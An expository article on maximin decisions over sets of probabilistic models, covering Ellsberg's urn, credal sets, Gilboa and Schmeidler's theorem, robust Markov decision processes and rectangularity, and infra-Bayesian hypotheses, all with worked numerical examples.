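# Maximin decisions over sets of models in infra-Bayesianism and robust reinforcement learning, and their dependence on the reward function

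## Ambiguity, sets of models and the maximin rule

Infra-Bayesianism and robust reinforcement learning are mathematical theories of how an agent should act when it cannot settle on one probabilistic model of its environment. In both, the agent works with a set of models and chooses the policy whose worst expected reward over the set is highest. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for cases in which, according to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, the true distribution need not lie in the learner's class of models. Which model in a set is worst depends on the agent's reward function, so the reward function appears in places where ordinary Bayesian theory does not use it. Critics object that what an agent learns step by step should not depend so strongly on its goals.

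### Environments, policies and realizability

The agent alternates between taking actions and receiving observations. An environment μ is a single, fully specified probabilistic rule that gives the next observation from the history and the agent's action. A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's next action from the history. A reward function, which the agent knows, assigns a number to actions and observations. An environment and a policy together generate a probability distribution over whole histories, so the total reward has an expected value, V(π, μ). If the agent knew μ, it would only have to find the π with the highest V(π, μ), which is simple in principle but may be hard to compute.

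A Bayesian agent that does not know μ starts with a prior, which assigns a weight w(μ) to each environment it considers, with the weights summing to 1. It picks the policy with the highest weighted average of V(π, μ). After each observation, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of that observation in that environment, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. An environment that starts with weight zero therefore stays at zero.

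Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among those the agent considers. For a countable list of environments this comes down to the true one having some positive weight, however small, which the literature calls a grain of truth. Strong results hold under it. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory post on infra-Bayesianism, cites a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins: if the agent keeps to one policy, its predictions of what it will observe converge to the true probabilities. (It may stay wrong about what would have happened under a policy it never tried.)

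Without the grain of truth, that guarantee no longer holds. The post gives the example of a learner that watches coin flips and assumes they are independent flips of one coin, with every bias equally likely beforehand. This learner follows Laplace's rule of succession: after h heads in n flips, it gives the next flip a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of being heads. If the flips strictly alternate, its estimate converges to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best that any biased coin can do. Suppose instead that the flips come in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven flips, five of them heads, the learner gives heads a probability of 6/9, and the next eight flips are all tails. It then gives heads a probability of 6/17, and the next sixteen flips are all heads. The estimate keeps swinging between roughly 1/3 and 2/3, and it favors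 the wrong outcome at the start of each new run. If the learner were rewarded for each correct guess, it would keep guessing about a third of the flips wrong, while always guessing the previous outcome would miss only one flip per run.

According to the post, a prior will nearly always leave out the truth, because the real world is computationally far more complex than any agent inside it, and an agent cannot specify a hypothesis more complex than itself. A commenter under *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected that the complexity of individual hypotheses is not what makes learning hard. For example, an unknown function might label each graph with the size of either its largest clique (points all joined to one another) or its largest independent set (points with no joins among them). No known efficient method computes either number in general, yet one query is enough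 to identify the function, because in a graph with every pair of its n points joined, the largest clique has n points and the largest independent set has one. A reply in the same thread granted this but called such cases contrived, and thought it extremely implausible that a class could be possible to specify, feasible to learn and still contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right for an agent in the open world, but less obviously so for an agent with a small and well-understood task.

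### Risk, ambiguity and Ellsberg's urn

The case for replacing a narrow prior with a set of distributions, rather than with a broader prior, is easiest to see in a single choice that involves no learning.

In a usage that goes back to the economist Frank Knight, risk is uncertainty with known probabilities, as with a fair die. Ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, is uncertainty about which distribution is right, with no probabilities over the candidates. The statistician L. J. Savage showed that anyone whose choices obey a short list of postulates acts as if they had exact probabilities for everything, so the distinction would not affect their choices. Ellsberg (1961) replied in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* with situations in which many reasonable people deliberately violate those postulates.

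Ellsberg's best-known urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A person makes two separate choices between bets on a ball drawn at random. The first is between $100 if the ball is red and $100 if it is black. The second is between $100 if it is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow. Ellsberg reported that people very frequently choose red in the first case and black or yellow in the second.

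No single prior yields both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of red, black and yellow, preferring red to black requires r > b, while preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. This holds for any prize size and any attitude to risk, because every bet has the same two possible payments.

A prior over the contents of the urn does not resolve the contradiction either. Someone who thinks all 61 possible numbers of black balls are equally likely gets b = 1/3 and should be indifferent within each pair. Any other prior also averages to a single distribution, so the same contradiction applies. A focus on the worst payment doesn't explain people's choices, because, as Ellsberg pointed out, each bet can pay either nothing or $100, so someone who looked only at these extremes would again be indifferent.

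These preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two options pay the same in some event, the amount they pay there should not affect the choice between them. The two bets in each pair pay the same on yellow, nothing in the first pair and $100 in the second, yet changing that common payment reverses the preference.

Suppose instead that the agent keeps every distribution consistent with the description, so r = 1/3 and b can be anything from 0 to 2/3. It values each bet by its lower expectation, the smallest expected value over that set. Following Ellsberg, let the prize be worth 6 and losing be worth 0.

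| Bet | Expected reward | Lower expectation | Where the minimum falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | every b |
| Black | 6b | 0 | b = 0, no black balls |
| Red or yellow | 6(1 − b) | 2 | b = 2/3, no yellow balls |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | every b |

The bet on red has a worst-case value of 2 and the bet on black 0, while the bet on black or yellow has 4 and the bet on red or yellow 2, so the rule gives the usual pattern of choices. The bet on black does worst in an urn without black balls, and the bet on red or yellow does worst in an urn without yellow balls, so no single urn gives both values. Ellsberg recognized that if these worst-case weights were treated as beliefs, the person's probabilities would depend on the payoffs. He preferred to say that the person does not expect the worst but chooses to act as if it were somewhat more likely than the best estimate suggests.

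He gathered his evidence informally, by putting the questions to people and letting them think. Savage himself was among those who wished to persist in the offending choices. *Decision under Uncertainty*, a survey by Hill (2018), reports that later experiments support the tendency to avoid ambiguity, but that people tend to favour the urn with unknown contents when a bet names one colour out of ten rather than one out of two. The urn is therefore good evidence that ambiguity affects choice, but weaker evidence that people always avoid it.

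### Credal sets and the maximin rule

A credal set C is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that if p and q belong to C, so does every mixture of them; closed means that C includes its boundary. Write E(f; p) for the expected value, under p, of a quantity f that depends on what happens. The lower expectation of f is

L(f) = min over p in C of E(f; p).

Requiring convexity does not change the minimum, because the expected value under a mixture of p and q lies between the values under p and q. In the urn example, C is a line segment, so checking its two ends is enough to find the minimum. Infra-Bayesian theory generalises credal sets to objects called infradistributions, but *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a sequence of introductory posts, stays with credal sets for mathematical simplicity.

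As with ordinary expectations, multiplying f by a positive number a and adding a constant c changes the lower expectation L(f) to aL(f) + c. For sums, however, only the inequality L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g) holds in general. For example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have lower expectation 0, but holding both has lower expectation 4, because the models that are worst for one bet are best for the other.

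For an agent that acts over time, a hypothesis H is a set of environments that share some constraint, and the maximin rule is:

choose π to maximise the min over μ in H of V(π, μ).

Let v(H) be the maximin policy's minimum expected reward over the environments in H. If the true environment belongs to H, the policy's expected reward in it is at least v(H). This bound does not depend on any prior probability assigned to the true environment.

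In the example of the coin with doubling runs, suppose the hypothesis is that the outcome switches sides at most nine times in the first 1,000 flips, at unknown moments. The actual sequence satisfies this hypothesis. An agent that repeats the last outcome then guesses at least 990 flips correctly, because it can be wrong only on the first flip and at the nine switches. It achieves this without ever specifying the rule that generates the runs. However, enlarging H can only lower v(H) or leave it unchanged, so a hypothesis that admits every environment is certainly true but usually guarantees very little.

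### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

Economists have justified taking the minimum, rather than some other summary of the set, with a representation theorem that derives the rule from conditions on preferences. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published in a journal in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler considered acts that assign to each state of nature a lottery with known odds. Two acts f and g can be mixed into αf + (1 − α)g, which in every state gives f's lottery with probability α and g's with probability 1 − α. Most of the axioms are familiar from expected utility. Preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and the agent is not indifferent between all acts. Two further axioms distinguish the theory from expected utility.

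A constant act gives the same lottery in every state. Certainty independence requires that, for every constant act h and every α strictly between 0 and 1, the agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers αf + (1 − α)h to αg + (1 − α)h. The classical independence axiom requires this for any act h, but the agent's preferences in the urn example violate it. The agent prefers the bet on red to the bet on black, but this preference reverses when each is mixed half and half with a bet on yellow. The black-yellow mixture has an expected reward of 2 in every urn, while the red-yellow mixture can fall to 1, because yellow hedges black but not red. A constant act can't hedge either bet, so mixing both with a sure 2 preserves the original preference, with red coming to 2 and black to 1 in the worst case.

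Uncertainty aversion is the axiom that an agent indifferent between f and g likes any mixture of them at least as much as f. For example, the bets on black and on yellow each have lower expectation 0, but hedging with a half-and-half mixture of the two raises the lower expectation to 2.

The theorem of Gilboa and Schmeidler is an equivalence. Setting aside the condition that the agent is not indifferent between everything, preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there exist a utility function u and a non-empty closed convex set C of probability distributions such that the agent weakly prefers f to g exactly when

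min over p in C of E(u(f); p) ≥ min over p in C of E(u(g); p).

The function u is unique up to its unit and zero point, and C is unique if the agent prefers some act to another. The proof first uses the axioms to construct a valuation with the arithmetic properties of a lower expectation. For each pattern of utilities with a positive value, a separation argument then gives a distribution at which the pattern's expected utility is lowest, and C is the closed convex hull of these distributions. The same set C therefore applies to every act, but the distribution in C that minimises expected utility can differ between acts.

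The result characterises choices but leaves open what C means. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggested that C may be either a set of priors that replaces the Bayesian's single prior, or the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, in which case the rule becomes Abraham Wald's minimax criterion. Hill doubts that C, read as a set of priors, represents belief alone. Given the same utility function, one agent is more averse to uncertainty than another if and only if its set contains the other's, so a small set can reflect either better information or just less aversion to uncertainty.

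Ellsberg proposed giving weight ρ to the expected reward under a best estimate and weight 1 − ρ to the lower expectation. With b = 1/3 as the estimate and ρ = 1/4, he obtained 2 for red, 0.5 for black, 2.5 for red or yellow and 4 for black or yellow. The plain maximin rule gives the same four values if b ranges only from 1/12 to 7/12. An observer therefore can't tell from these choices whether the agent has evidence against the extreme urns or just worries about them less. A credal set inferred from choices may reflect some of the agent's attitudes even before any updating, though a set that a modeller writes down from known constraints need not.

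### Ambiguity inside a hypothesis and uncertainty between hypotheses

An example in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* helps distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that readers new to infra-Bayesianism often confuse. There are two yes-no questions, and the answer to each is independently yes with probability 1/2. Omega, a powerful predictor, chooses which question to ask. The player may answer or decline. A right answer wins 1.1 and a wrong answer loses 1.

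Bob is a Bayesian with one joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice, and he assumes his own answer affects neither. Whichever question he is asked, he gives one of the two answers a probability of at least 1/2, so he expects at least 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05 and plays. But Omega predicts Bob's answers and, if he would get any question wrong, asks him such a question. This happens three times in four, so his actual expected payoff is 1.1/4 − 3/4 = −0.475 per round.

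Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, represents her beliefs as the set of all joint distributions in which the answers are fair and independent and Omega selects the question in any way. Every fixed plan of answering has a negative expectation under some distribution in that set, while declining has expectation zero under all of them, so she declines. Her choice depends on Omega's foresight. If she could answer by tossing a coin that Omega cannot predict, her expectation would be 0.05 whatever the question, and she would play under the maximin rule.

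Her set is a single hypothesis, that Omega may select the question in any way, and the ambiguity lies inside it because she puts no probabilities on the ways it could be true. She may also doubt the hypothesis as a whole and suspect that Omega picks the question by an ordinary coin toss, in which case playing is worth 0.05. She can assign ordinary prior weights to the two hypotheses. If w is the weight on the coin toss and she averages the lower expectations under the two hypotheses, playing by a fixed plan is worth 0.05w − 0.475(1 − w), which is positive only when w exceeds about 0.905.

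Merging the levels changes her decision. If she pools both hypotheses into one set, the coin-tossing Omega adds nothing, since the set already contained that distribution, and she declines however plausible she finds the coin toss. If she instead spreads a prior over all of Omega's selection rules, she has a single distribution again and plays, like Bob. Keeping the levels separate also lets her update w on evidence by Bayes' rule, but updating within a set, even in an example as small as Ellsberg's urn, raises the question of how the reward function matters.

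## Robust Markov decision processes

Ellsberg's urn involves a single choice, but an agent that acts many times must also weigh each action's immediate reward against the situation the action leads to. The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, and its robust version applies the maximin rule to sets of transition probabilities. Under a condition called rectangularity, the robust version is almost as easy to solve as the ordinary one. Without that condition, the usual method can give the right answer for some reward functions and the wrong answer for others.

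### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. At each step the agent observes the current state s and takes an action a. The next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives the reward r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The full table P of these probabilities is called a transition kernel. Each kernel corresponds to one environment, with the states as observations.

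A reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Let v(s) be the highest expected discounted reward that the agent can get from state s onwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

The equation reduces a choice between whole policies to one choice per state, because v(s′) already accounts for everything that can happen after the next step. Solving long problems this way is called dynamic programming.

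A simple example has two states and a discount factor of 0.9. In the good state, the risky action gives a reward of 1, then keeps the agent there with probability p and otherwise moves it to a bad state, where the reward is 0 forever. The safe action gives a reward of 0.2 and always keeps the agent in the good state, so always choosing it has value 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.0. Always choosing the risky action has value x = 1 + 0.9px, so x = 1/(1 − 0.9p). If the agent knows that p = 0.7, this is 1/0.37, or about 2.70, and the risky action is better.

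### The robust Bellman equation

A robust Markov decision process replaces each distribution P(· | s, a) with a set C(s, a) of next-state distributions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, motivates this with an agent that has only a finite record of past transitions. The observed frequencies suggest one kernel, but a policy that does well under it may do badly under others that fit the record about equally well. The robust Bellman equation is:

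v(s) = max over a of the min over p in C(s, a) of the sum over s′ of p(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

As Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a robust Markov decision process is equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game. The agent picks an action, then an opponent called nature picks the distribution from C(s, a) that is worst for the agent, then chance draws the next state. The opponent is a way of describing the minimum, so the real environment need not be hostile.

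Suppose now that the agent in the example knows only that p lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The good state is worth more than the bad one, so the risky action has its lowest value at p = 0.5. Taking the risk at every step is then worth 1/0.55, or about 1.82, so the safe action, still worth 2.0, is better. Putting v = 2 into the robust Bellman equation confirms this: the risky action gives 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, while the safe one gives 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2. The two policies are equally good at p = 5/9, so the agent chooses the safe action whenever the lower end of the interval is below about 0.556, however high the upper end is. If p is really 0.7, this choice loses the agent about 0.70 in value.

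Learning about p can't raise the guarantee here. An agent that knew p = 0.5 would also play safe and get 2.0, so no policy can guarantee more than that over the whole interval.

One can solve the equation by putting any guess for v into the right-hand side, taking the result as the next guess, and repeating. Starting from a guess of zero, the value of the good state goes 1, 1.45, 1.65, 1.74, 1.78, 1.81, converging to 2. The first five rounds select the risky action and the sixth switches to the safe one. The early rounds select the risky action because round n gives the best guarantee for an agent with n steps left, and an agent near the end has little to lose by falling.

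If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the discounted expectations computed from them differ by at most γd. Taking a minimum over distributions and then a maximum over actions can't widen that gap. Each round of the procedure therefore multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most γ, so there is exactly one solution and the rounds converge to it from any starting guess.

### Rectangularity

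That argument shows that the equation has a solution, but not that the solution is the best guaranteed reward. The solution is the best guaranteed reward only if nature's choices in different states do not restrict one another.

A set of kernels is (s,a)-rectangular if one can pick a distribution from C(s, a) separately for every state and action and always end up with a kernel in the set. The equation above relies on this, since it takes a separate minimum for each action. Under s-rectangularity, choices at different states are still independent, but nature's choice for one action may restrict its choices for other actions in the same state. Nature then picks from a set C(s) whose members specify one distribution pₐ for each action a, and the agent may gain by randomising. Its equation becomes:

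v(s) = max over probabilities π(a) of the min over members of C(s) of the sum over a and s′ of π(a) · pₐ(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) credits Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) with proving that dynamic programming works under (s,a)-rectangularity, and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) with extending this to s-rectangularity.

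When the agent's policy is fixed and depends only on the current state, nature faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the same states, the members of C(s) as its actions, and the agent's rewards with their signs reversed. In such a process, a single choice for each state is optimal from every starting state. Rectangularity guarantees that these worst-case distributions combine into a kernel that belongs to the set, so the worst case computed state by state can occur. Grand-Clément shows that if C(s) is also closed and convex, the agent has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, such a policy exists even without convexity and does not need to be randomised.

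An example adapted from the same notes shows how much these conditions matter. A room has two doors. One leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, and both states lead back to the room. The left door leads to the rewarding state with probability p, and the right door with probability 1 − p. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that knew which door to take would get a discounted return of 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74.

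| What nature may choose | The agent's best policy | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| A destination for each door separately | Any | 0 |
| p from [0, 1], afresh on each visit, before the agent picks a door | Toss a coin on each visit | 2.37 |
| p from [0, 1], once and for all | Toss a coin on each visit | 2.37 |
| p = 0 or p = 1, once and for all | Toss a coin once, then use the door now known to be right | 4.29 |

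The first row is the (s,a)-rectangular version. It ignores that one door is good whenever the other is bad, so nature sends both doors to the state with zero reward. The other three rows keep that link within the room and are s-rectangular. In the last row, the set isn't convex, and a policy that depends on the history does better than every policy that doesn't.

Adding the values between p = 0 and p = 1 thus lowers the guarantee, even though making a set of distributions convex never changes a lower expectation. In a mixture of the two environments, a single coin toss at the start decides which door is right on every visit, and the learning policy still gets 4.29. With p = 1/2, the coin is tossed again on each visit, so earlier visits don't help the policy predict which door is right.

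The best guarantee is often the same whether nature sets the probabilities once or changes them over time. Grand-Clément proves this for closed (s,a)-rectangular sets, even if nature reacts to each action. It also holds for closed, convex s-rectangular sets if nature moves after seeing the state but before the action.

### What is lost without rectangularity

In a simplified form of another of Grand-Clément's examples, a coin toss puts the agent in state A or state B, and the same unknown number p, between 0 and 1, governs both states. In A the agent receives 1 − p on average. In B it can decline a bet and get 0, or accept and receive 2p − 1 on average. The set of models isn't rectangular, because fixing p in one state fixes it in the other.

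An agent in B that still considers every p possible should decline the bet, because accepting loses 1 if p = 0. Before the toss, however, a plan to accept in B with probability q has an expected reward of ½(1 − q) if p = 0 and ½q if p = 1, with intermediate values for p in between. The worst-case expected reward is highest at q = 1/2, where it is 1/4. Always declining guarantees only 0, because state A gives no reward if p = 1. The bet in B hedges the risk in A, much as yellow hedged black in Ellsberg's urn.

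The robust Bellman equation assigns A a value of 0, with the minimum at p = 1, and B a value of 0, with declining as the best action. It therefore values the whole problem at 0, although the agent can guarantee 1/4 by hedging. The plan the agent judges best beforehand is also no longer the one it judges best in B, a failure of what the literature calls dynamic consistency. Rectangularity would give A and B separate, independent unknowns. Hedging would then not help, so the agent would judge declining best both beforehand and in B, and 0 would be the correct value.

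Computation is also harder without rectangularity. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a theorem of Wiesemann and colleagues that, when a convex polytope of kernels satisfies no rectangularity condition, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard. Computer scientists widely doubt that any efficient general method exists for such problems.

Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from one by Joel Goh and coauthors, that computing the worst case can be NP-hard. A traveller moves between n places joined by one-way roads, makes no choices, and earns 1 on each visit to a home town. Nature sets the probability of each road, under the constraint that the probabilities of the roads into each place also sum to 1. This constraint couples Nature's choices at different places and keeps the average time between visits to the home town to at most n steps. The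 worst-case value reaches its lower limit of 1/(1 − γ^n) exactly when some tour passes through every place once before returning home. Computing the worst-case value therefore also determines whether such a tour exists, which is a known NP-hard problem.

Grand-Clément also proves that, for a closed convex set of kernels, the robust Bellman equation gives the right value for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor if and only if the set is s-rectangular. For a coupled set, whether the problem can be solved state by state depends on the reward function. For example, if the bet in B paid 1 − 2p instead of 2p − 1, then p = 1 would be worst in both states, no hedge would exist, and the equation would correctly give 0.

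Grand-Clément and colleagues found the same dependence in r-rectangular sets, where every next-state distribution is a fixed mixture of a few shared distributions that nature chooses independently. Dynamic programming works for these sets when the reward depends only on the current state and action, but can fail when it also depends on the next state. Even when it works, each policy's worst-case value is the same as over a larger, rectangular set, so the seemingly finer description of the uncertainty doesn't make the evaluation of any policy less pessimistic.

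### Results beyond rectangular sets

Rectangular sets are convenient, but *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that (s,a)-rectangular sets can make policies overly conservative. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a simple alternative, a set defined by a single limit on how far the whole kernel may deviate from a reference kernel. If nature uses more of the allowed deviation to make one state worse, less remains for the others. The smallest rectangular set containing this one would let nature use the full deviation everywhere at once.

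*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) identifies a class of these sets to which the general hardness result doesn't apply. Sets in this class limit the total deviation by an Lp norm, one of a family of distance measures that includes Euclidean distance. But the contraction argument for the robust Bellman equation doesn't apply to them either, so solving these problems requires other methods.

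*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) avoids the Bellman equation by replacing discounted reward with average reward per step over an unlimited time. Under this criterion, it shows how to turn a learning algorithm with sublinear regret into an optimal robust policy without assuming rectangularity. Regret is the shortfall from what the best policy for the actual kernel would have earned, and it is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps.

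The clearest case is when nature has to fix one kernel for good. An algorithm with sublinear regret under every kernel in the set then earns the same long-run average reward as an agent that knew the kernel from the start. No policy can earn a higher average under any of the kernels, so no policy can have a higher minimum over the set, whether or not the set is rectangular. In the last row of the door example, the agent makes at most one mistake and then collects the prize on every second step, for an average of 1/2. Tossing a coin on every visit would average only 1/4.

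Learning can therefore replace pessimism, but only under favourable conditions. Early mistakes do not affect the long-run average, but a discounted criterion weights them most heavily. If one of the doors trapped the agent in a state with no reward, the agent could not recover from a wrong first try, and no algorithm would have sublinear regret. The argument would also fail if nature could switch the doors between visits.

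### Training at the centre of a known set

Most of this theory takes the set of kernels as given. In robust reinforcement learning, as Appel and Kosoy describe it, each C(s, a) is usually a ball, the set of all distributions within some distance of a centre. The agent trains on data from the centre and must perform well anywhere in the ball. The centre typically represents a simulator, and the rest of the ball represents ways the physical world might differ from it. In the example with the risky action, the simulator would have p = 0.7 and the ball would run from 0.5 to 0.9. An agent that optimised for the simulator would take the risk and get only 1.82 in a world where p = 0.5.

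Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making*, tested a version of this set-up on small wheeled robots. They added a bias to the robots' recorded positions, trained a model on the corrupted data and defined a ball of possible environments around it. A robot that planned against the worst environment in the ball reached its goal in every experiment, while one that planned with the model alone crashed into obstacles unless the shortest path was clear. The robots minimised free energy, which is the expected loss plus a penalty for behaviour that departs from a reference model. The experiment therefore supports planning for the worst case in a ball, but not specifically the plain maximin rule for reward.

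The size of the ball can change which action the agent chooses. Shafiei and colleagues measured distance from the trained model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and increases as they become more different. With such a ball around p = 0.7, the agent in the example would switch from the risky to the safe action once the radius exceeded about 0.046, the divergence at which p = 5/9 enters the ball. If the designer instead builds the set from data so that it contains the true kernel with a probability of at least 95%, the policy's robust value is a lower bound on its expected reward with at least that probability. This guarantee assumes that a single kernel generated the data and will still apply when the agent acts.

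Appel and Kosoy drop the assumption that the agent knows the set. Their agent has no trusted simulator and learns directly from the real environment. It considers many hypotheses, each of which assigns every action a convex set of distributions over observations. Nature may choose a different distribution from these sets each time, even in response to the agent's past actions. In one of their examples, a household robot can predict its own movements and the behaviour of objects with ordinary probabilities, but can describe the people around it only with sets of distributions.

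The agent can't always find out which set is right, but it may not need to. Suppose the agent faces the risky-action problem in many separate rounds, each with a one-in-ten chance of ending after every step, which has the same effect as the discount. Under one hypothesis, p is between 0.5 and 0.9, and the safe action has the best guarantee, 2.0. Under another, p is between 0.6 and 0.8, and the risky action has the best guarantee, 1/0.46, or about 2.17. If nature always chooses 0.7, both hypotheses are true, so no amount of data will rule either out.

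Appel and Kosoy prove bounds on regret, which they measure against the maximin value of a true hypothesis. An agent that keeps taking the risk at p = 0.7 earns about 2.70 per round, more than either hypothesis guarantees. If nature later starts choosing 0.5, the narrower hypothesis turns out to be false, and the agent only has to match the remaining guarantee of 2.0, which it can do in later rounds by playing safe.

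## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses and their decision rule

An infra-Bayesian agent weighs many sets of models against each other using an ordinary prior over the sets, and takes a minimum within each set. Kosoy and Appel presented the theory in 2020 in a series of forum posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, credited to Diffractor (Appel's forum name) and Vanessa.

### Learning without a true model

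Kosoy and Appel wanted guarantees for agents whose models leave out the true environment. Learning theory had such results for prediction, but Kosoy and Appel found few for agents whose actions affect what they observe. Even for a Bayesian agent that only predicts, the best result they found assumes ergodicity, which roughly means that the process settles into a fixed long-run distribution. On AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, Kosoy objected that a physical system settles only when it reaches thermodynamic equilibrium, and that everything interesting in the world happens before then.

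An agent can do well in every environment it considers and still fail badly elsewhere. David Matolcsi gives an example in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023). An agent repeatedly chooses between a good action and a bad one, each with a fixed loss, and sees a 0 or a 1 after each choice. In every environment it considers, each digit is drawn independently, with probabilities that depend only on the action. The agent takes the bad action as long as the digits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the good action once the pattern breaks. In the environments it considers, this happens soon, and the agent takes at most about 2.2 bad actions on average. But if the real digits alternate forever, it takes the bad action forever.

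Matolcsi concedes that this policy is contrived, but he shows that even the best policy for a given prior can fail in a similar way. Suppose the digits spell out Morse code messages that promise a large reward if the agent keeps taking the bad action until some later turn. If the agent's prior gives more weight to the messages being true than to any other explanation of the code, the agent may comply, get nothing, read a new promise and comply again.

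Kosoy and Appel responded by assuming only that the environment has some simple properties that the agent can exploit. In Matolcsi's first example, one such property is that the costs depend only on the actions. A hypothesis can include this property and place no constraints on the digits. Always taking the good action then has the best guarantee, and a policy that nearly matches this guarantee in every environment can't keep taking the bad action, whatever the digits are.

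### A hypothesis about part of the world

The standard example is an infinite sequence of binary digits in which every even-numbered digit is 0. The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that give this property probability 1. The set is convex because any mixture of two such distributions also gives the property probability 1. The odd-numbered digits can follow any pattern, including one that no computer could generate.

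Suppose the agent can bet on each digit before seeing it, gaining 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, or pass and get 0. Under this hypothesis, a bet on 0 in an even place always gains 1. In an odd place, either bet loses 1 in the worst case, so the agent passes. Over 1,000 digits it gains 500, whatever the digits in odd places are.

If a Bayesian instead puts a prior over all the distributions in the set, the prior averages to a single distribution, as with Ellsberg's urn, and that distribution assigns definite probabilities to the odd digits too. Kosoy objected on AXRP that an agent can only work with distributions simple enough for it to compute, so a Bayesian agent is in effect certain that the whole world is that simple. An infra-Bayesian agent can believe that one aspect of the world is simple without believing that the rest is.

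### A prior over hypotheses

The agent doesn't know in advance which simple properties hold. It may also consider that the even digits are all 1, or that each digit repeats the one before. Call its hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, with prior weights w₁, w₂ and so on that sum to 1. The infra-Bayesian decision rule is:

choose π to maximise the sum over i of wᵢ · [min over μ in Hᵢ of V(π, μ)].

If every hypothesis contains just one environment, this is the Bayesian rule. If there is only one hypothesis, it is the maximin rule.

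In the earlier example with a risky and a safe action, suppose the agent gives weight w to the narrower range for p and 1 − w to the wider one. Always taking the risky action is then worth 2.17w + 1.82(1 − w), while always taking the safe one is worth 2.0, so the agent takes the risky action if w is above about 0.51.

As Kosoy explained on AXRP, one can also combine the hypotheses into a single set, which contains every mixture formed by taking one environment from each hypothesis and weighting them by the prior. Nature's choice within one hypothesis doesn't restrict its choice within another, so the minimum of the weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the minimums. Pooling the environments without mixing them would discard the weights, as in the example of Ingrid and Omega.

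### When total ignorance drops out

Suppose an agent must choose between two slot machines. Machine A pays 1 with probability 0.6, and machine B pays 1 with probability 0.4. The agent gives weight 0.95 to the hypothesis that these probabilities are correct and weight 0.05 to a hypothesis of total ignorance, under which anything could happen. Under total ignorance, the worst case is 0 for both machines.

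| Choice | Slot machines work as described | Total ignorance, worst case | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Machine B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.38 |

Total ignorance adds 0.05 × 0 to both values, so it doesn't affect the choice. A would still be better if the weight on ignorance were 0.5 or 0.99. More generally, a hypothesis with the same worst-case value c for every policy adds the same constant to every total, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. This is true even when c is high, as with a hypothesis under which the agent gets 1 whatever it does.

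This depends on the reward function. Suppose the agent can also phone its family, which is worth 0.1 even if a meteor is coming. Under total ignorance, the agent would now phone. If the weight on ignorance is u, machine A is worth 0.6(1 − u) and phoning is worth 0.1, so phoning is better only if u is above 5/6. With u = 0.05, the agent still plays machine A, whereas an agent that pooled everything into one set would always phone.

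### From credal sets to infradistributions

Credal sets are enough for an agent that chooses a policy in advance and sticks to it. Kosoy and Appel needed a more general object for an agent that updates on observations and still follows its original policy. For each model, such an agent has to keep track of how probable the observations were and how much reward it would have expected had it observed something else.

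An infradistribution therefore contains pairs (m, b). Here m gives each outcome a non-negative weight, as a probability distribution does, but the weights need not sum to 1, and b is a constant. The value of a reward f is

L(f) = min over (m, b) of [the sum over outcomes x of m(x) · f(x), plus b].

If every m sums to 1 and every b is 0, this is the lower expectation over a credal set, which Kosoy calls a crisp infradistribution. (The 2020 introduction also allows m to have negative parts, but these only matter in intermediate steps.)

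For example, suppose only one outcome remains possible, with reward x, and consider the two pairs (0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4). In the first pair, the agent's observations had probability 0.5, and the cases that didn't happen contributed 0.2 to its expected reward. The value is the smaller of 0.5x + 0.2 and 0.2x + 0.4. It is 0.45 at x = 0.5 and 0.6 at x = 1, so doubling the reward raises the value by only a third. With a credal set over a single outcome, the value would be x.

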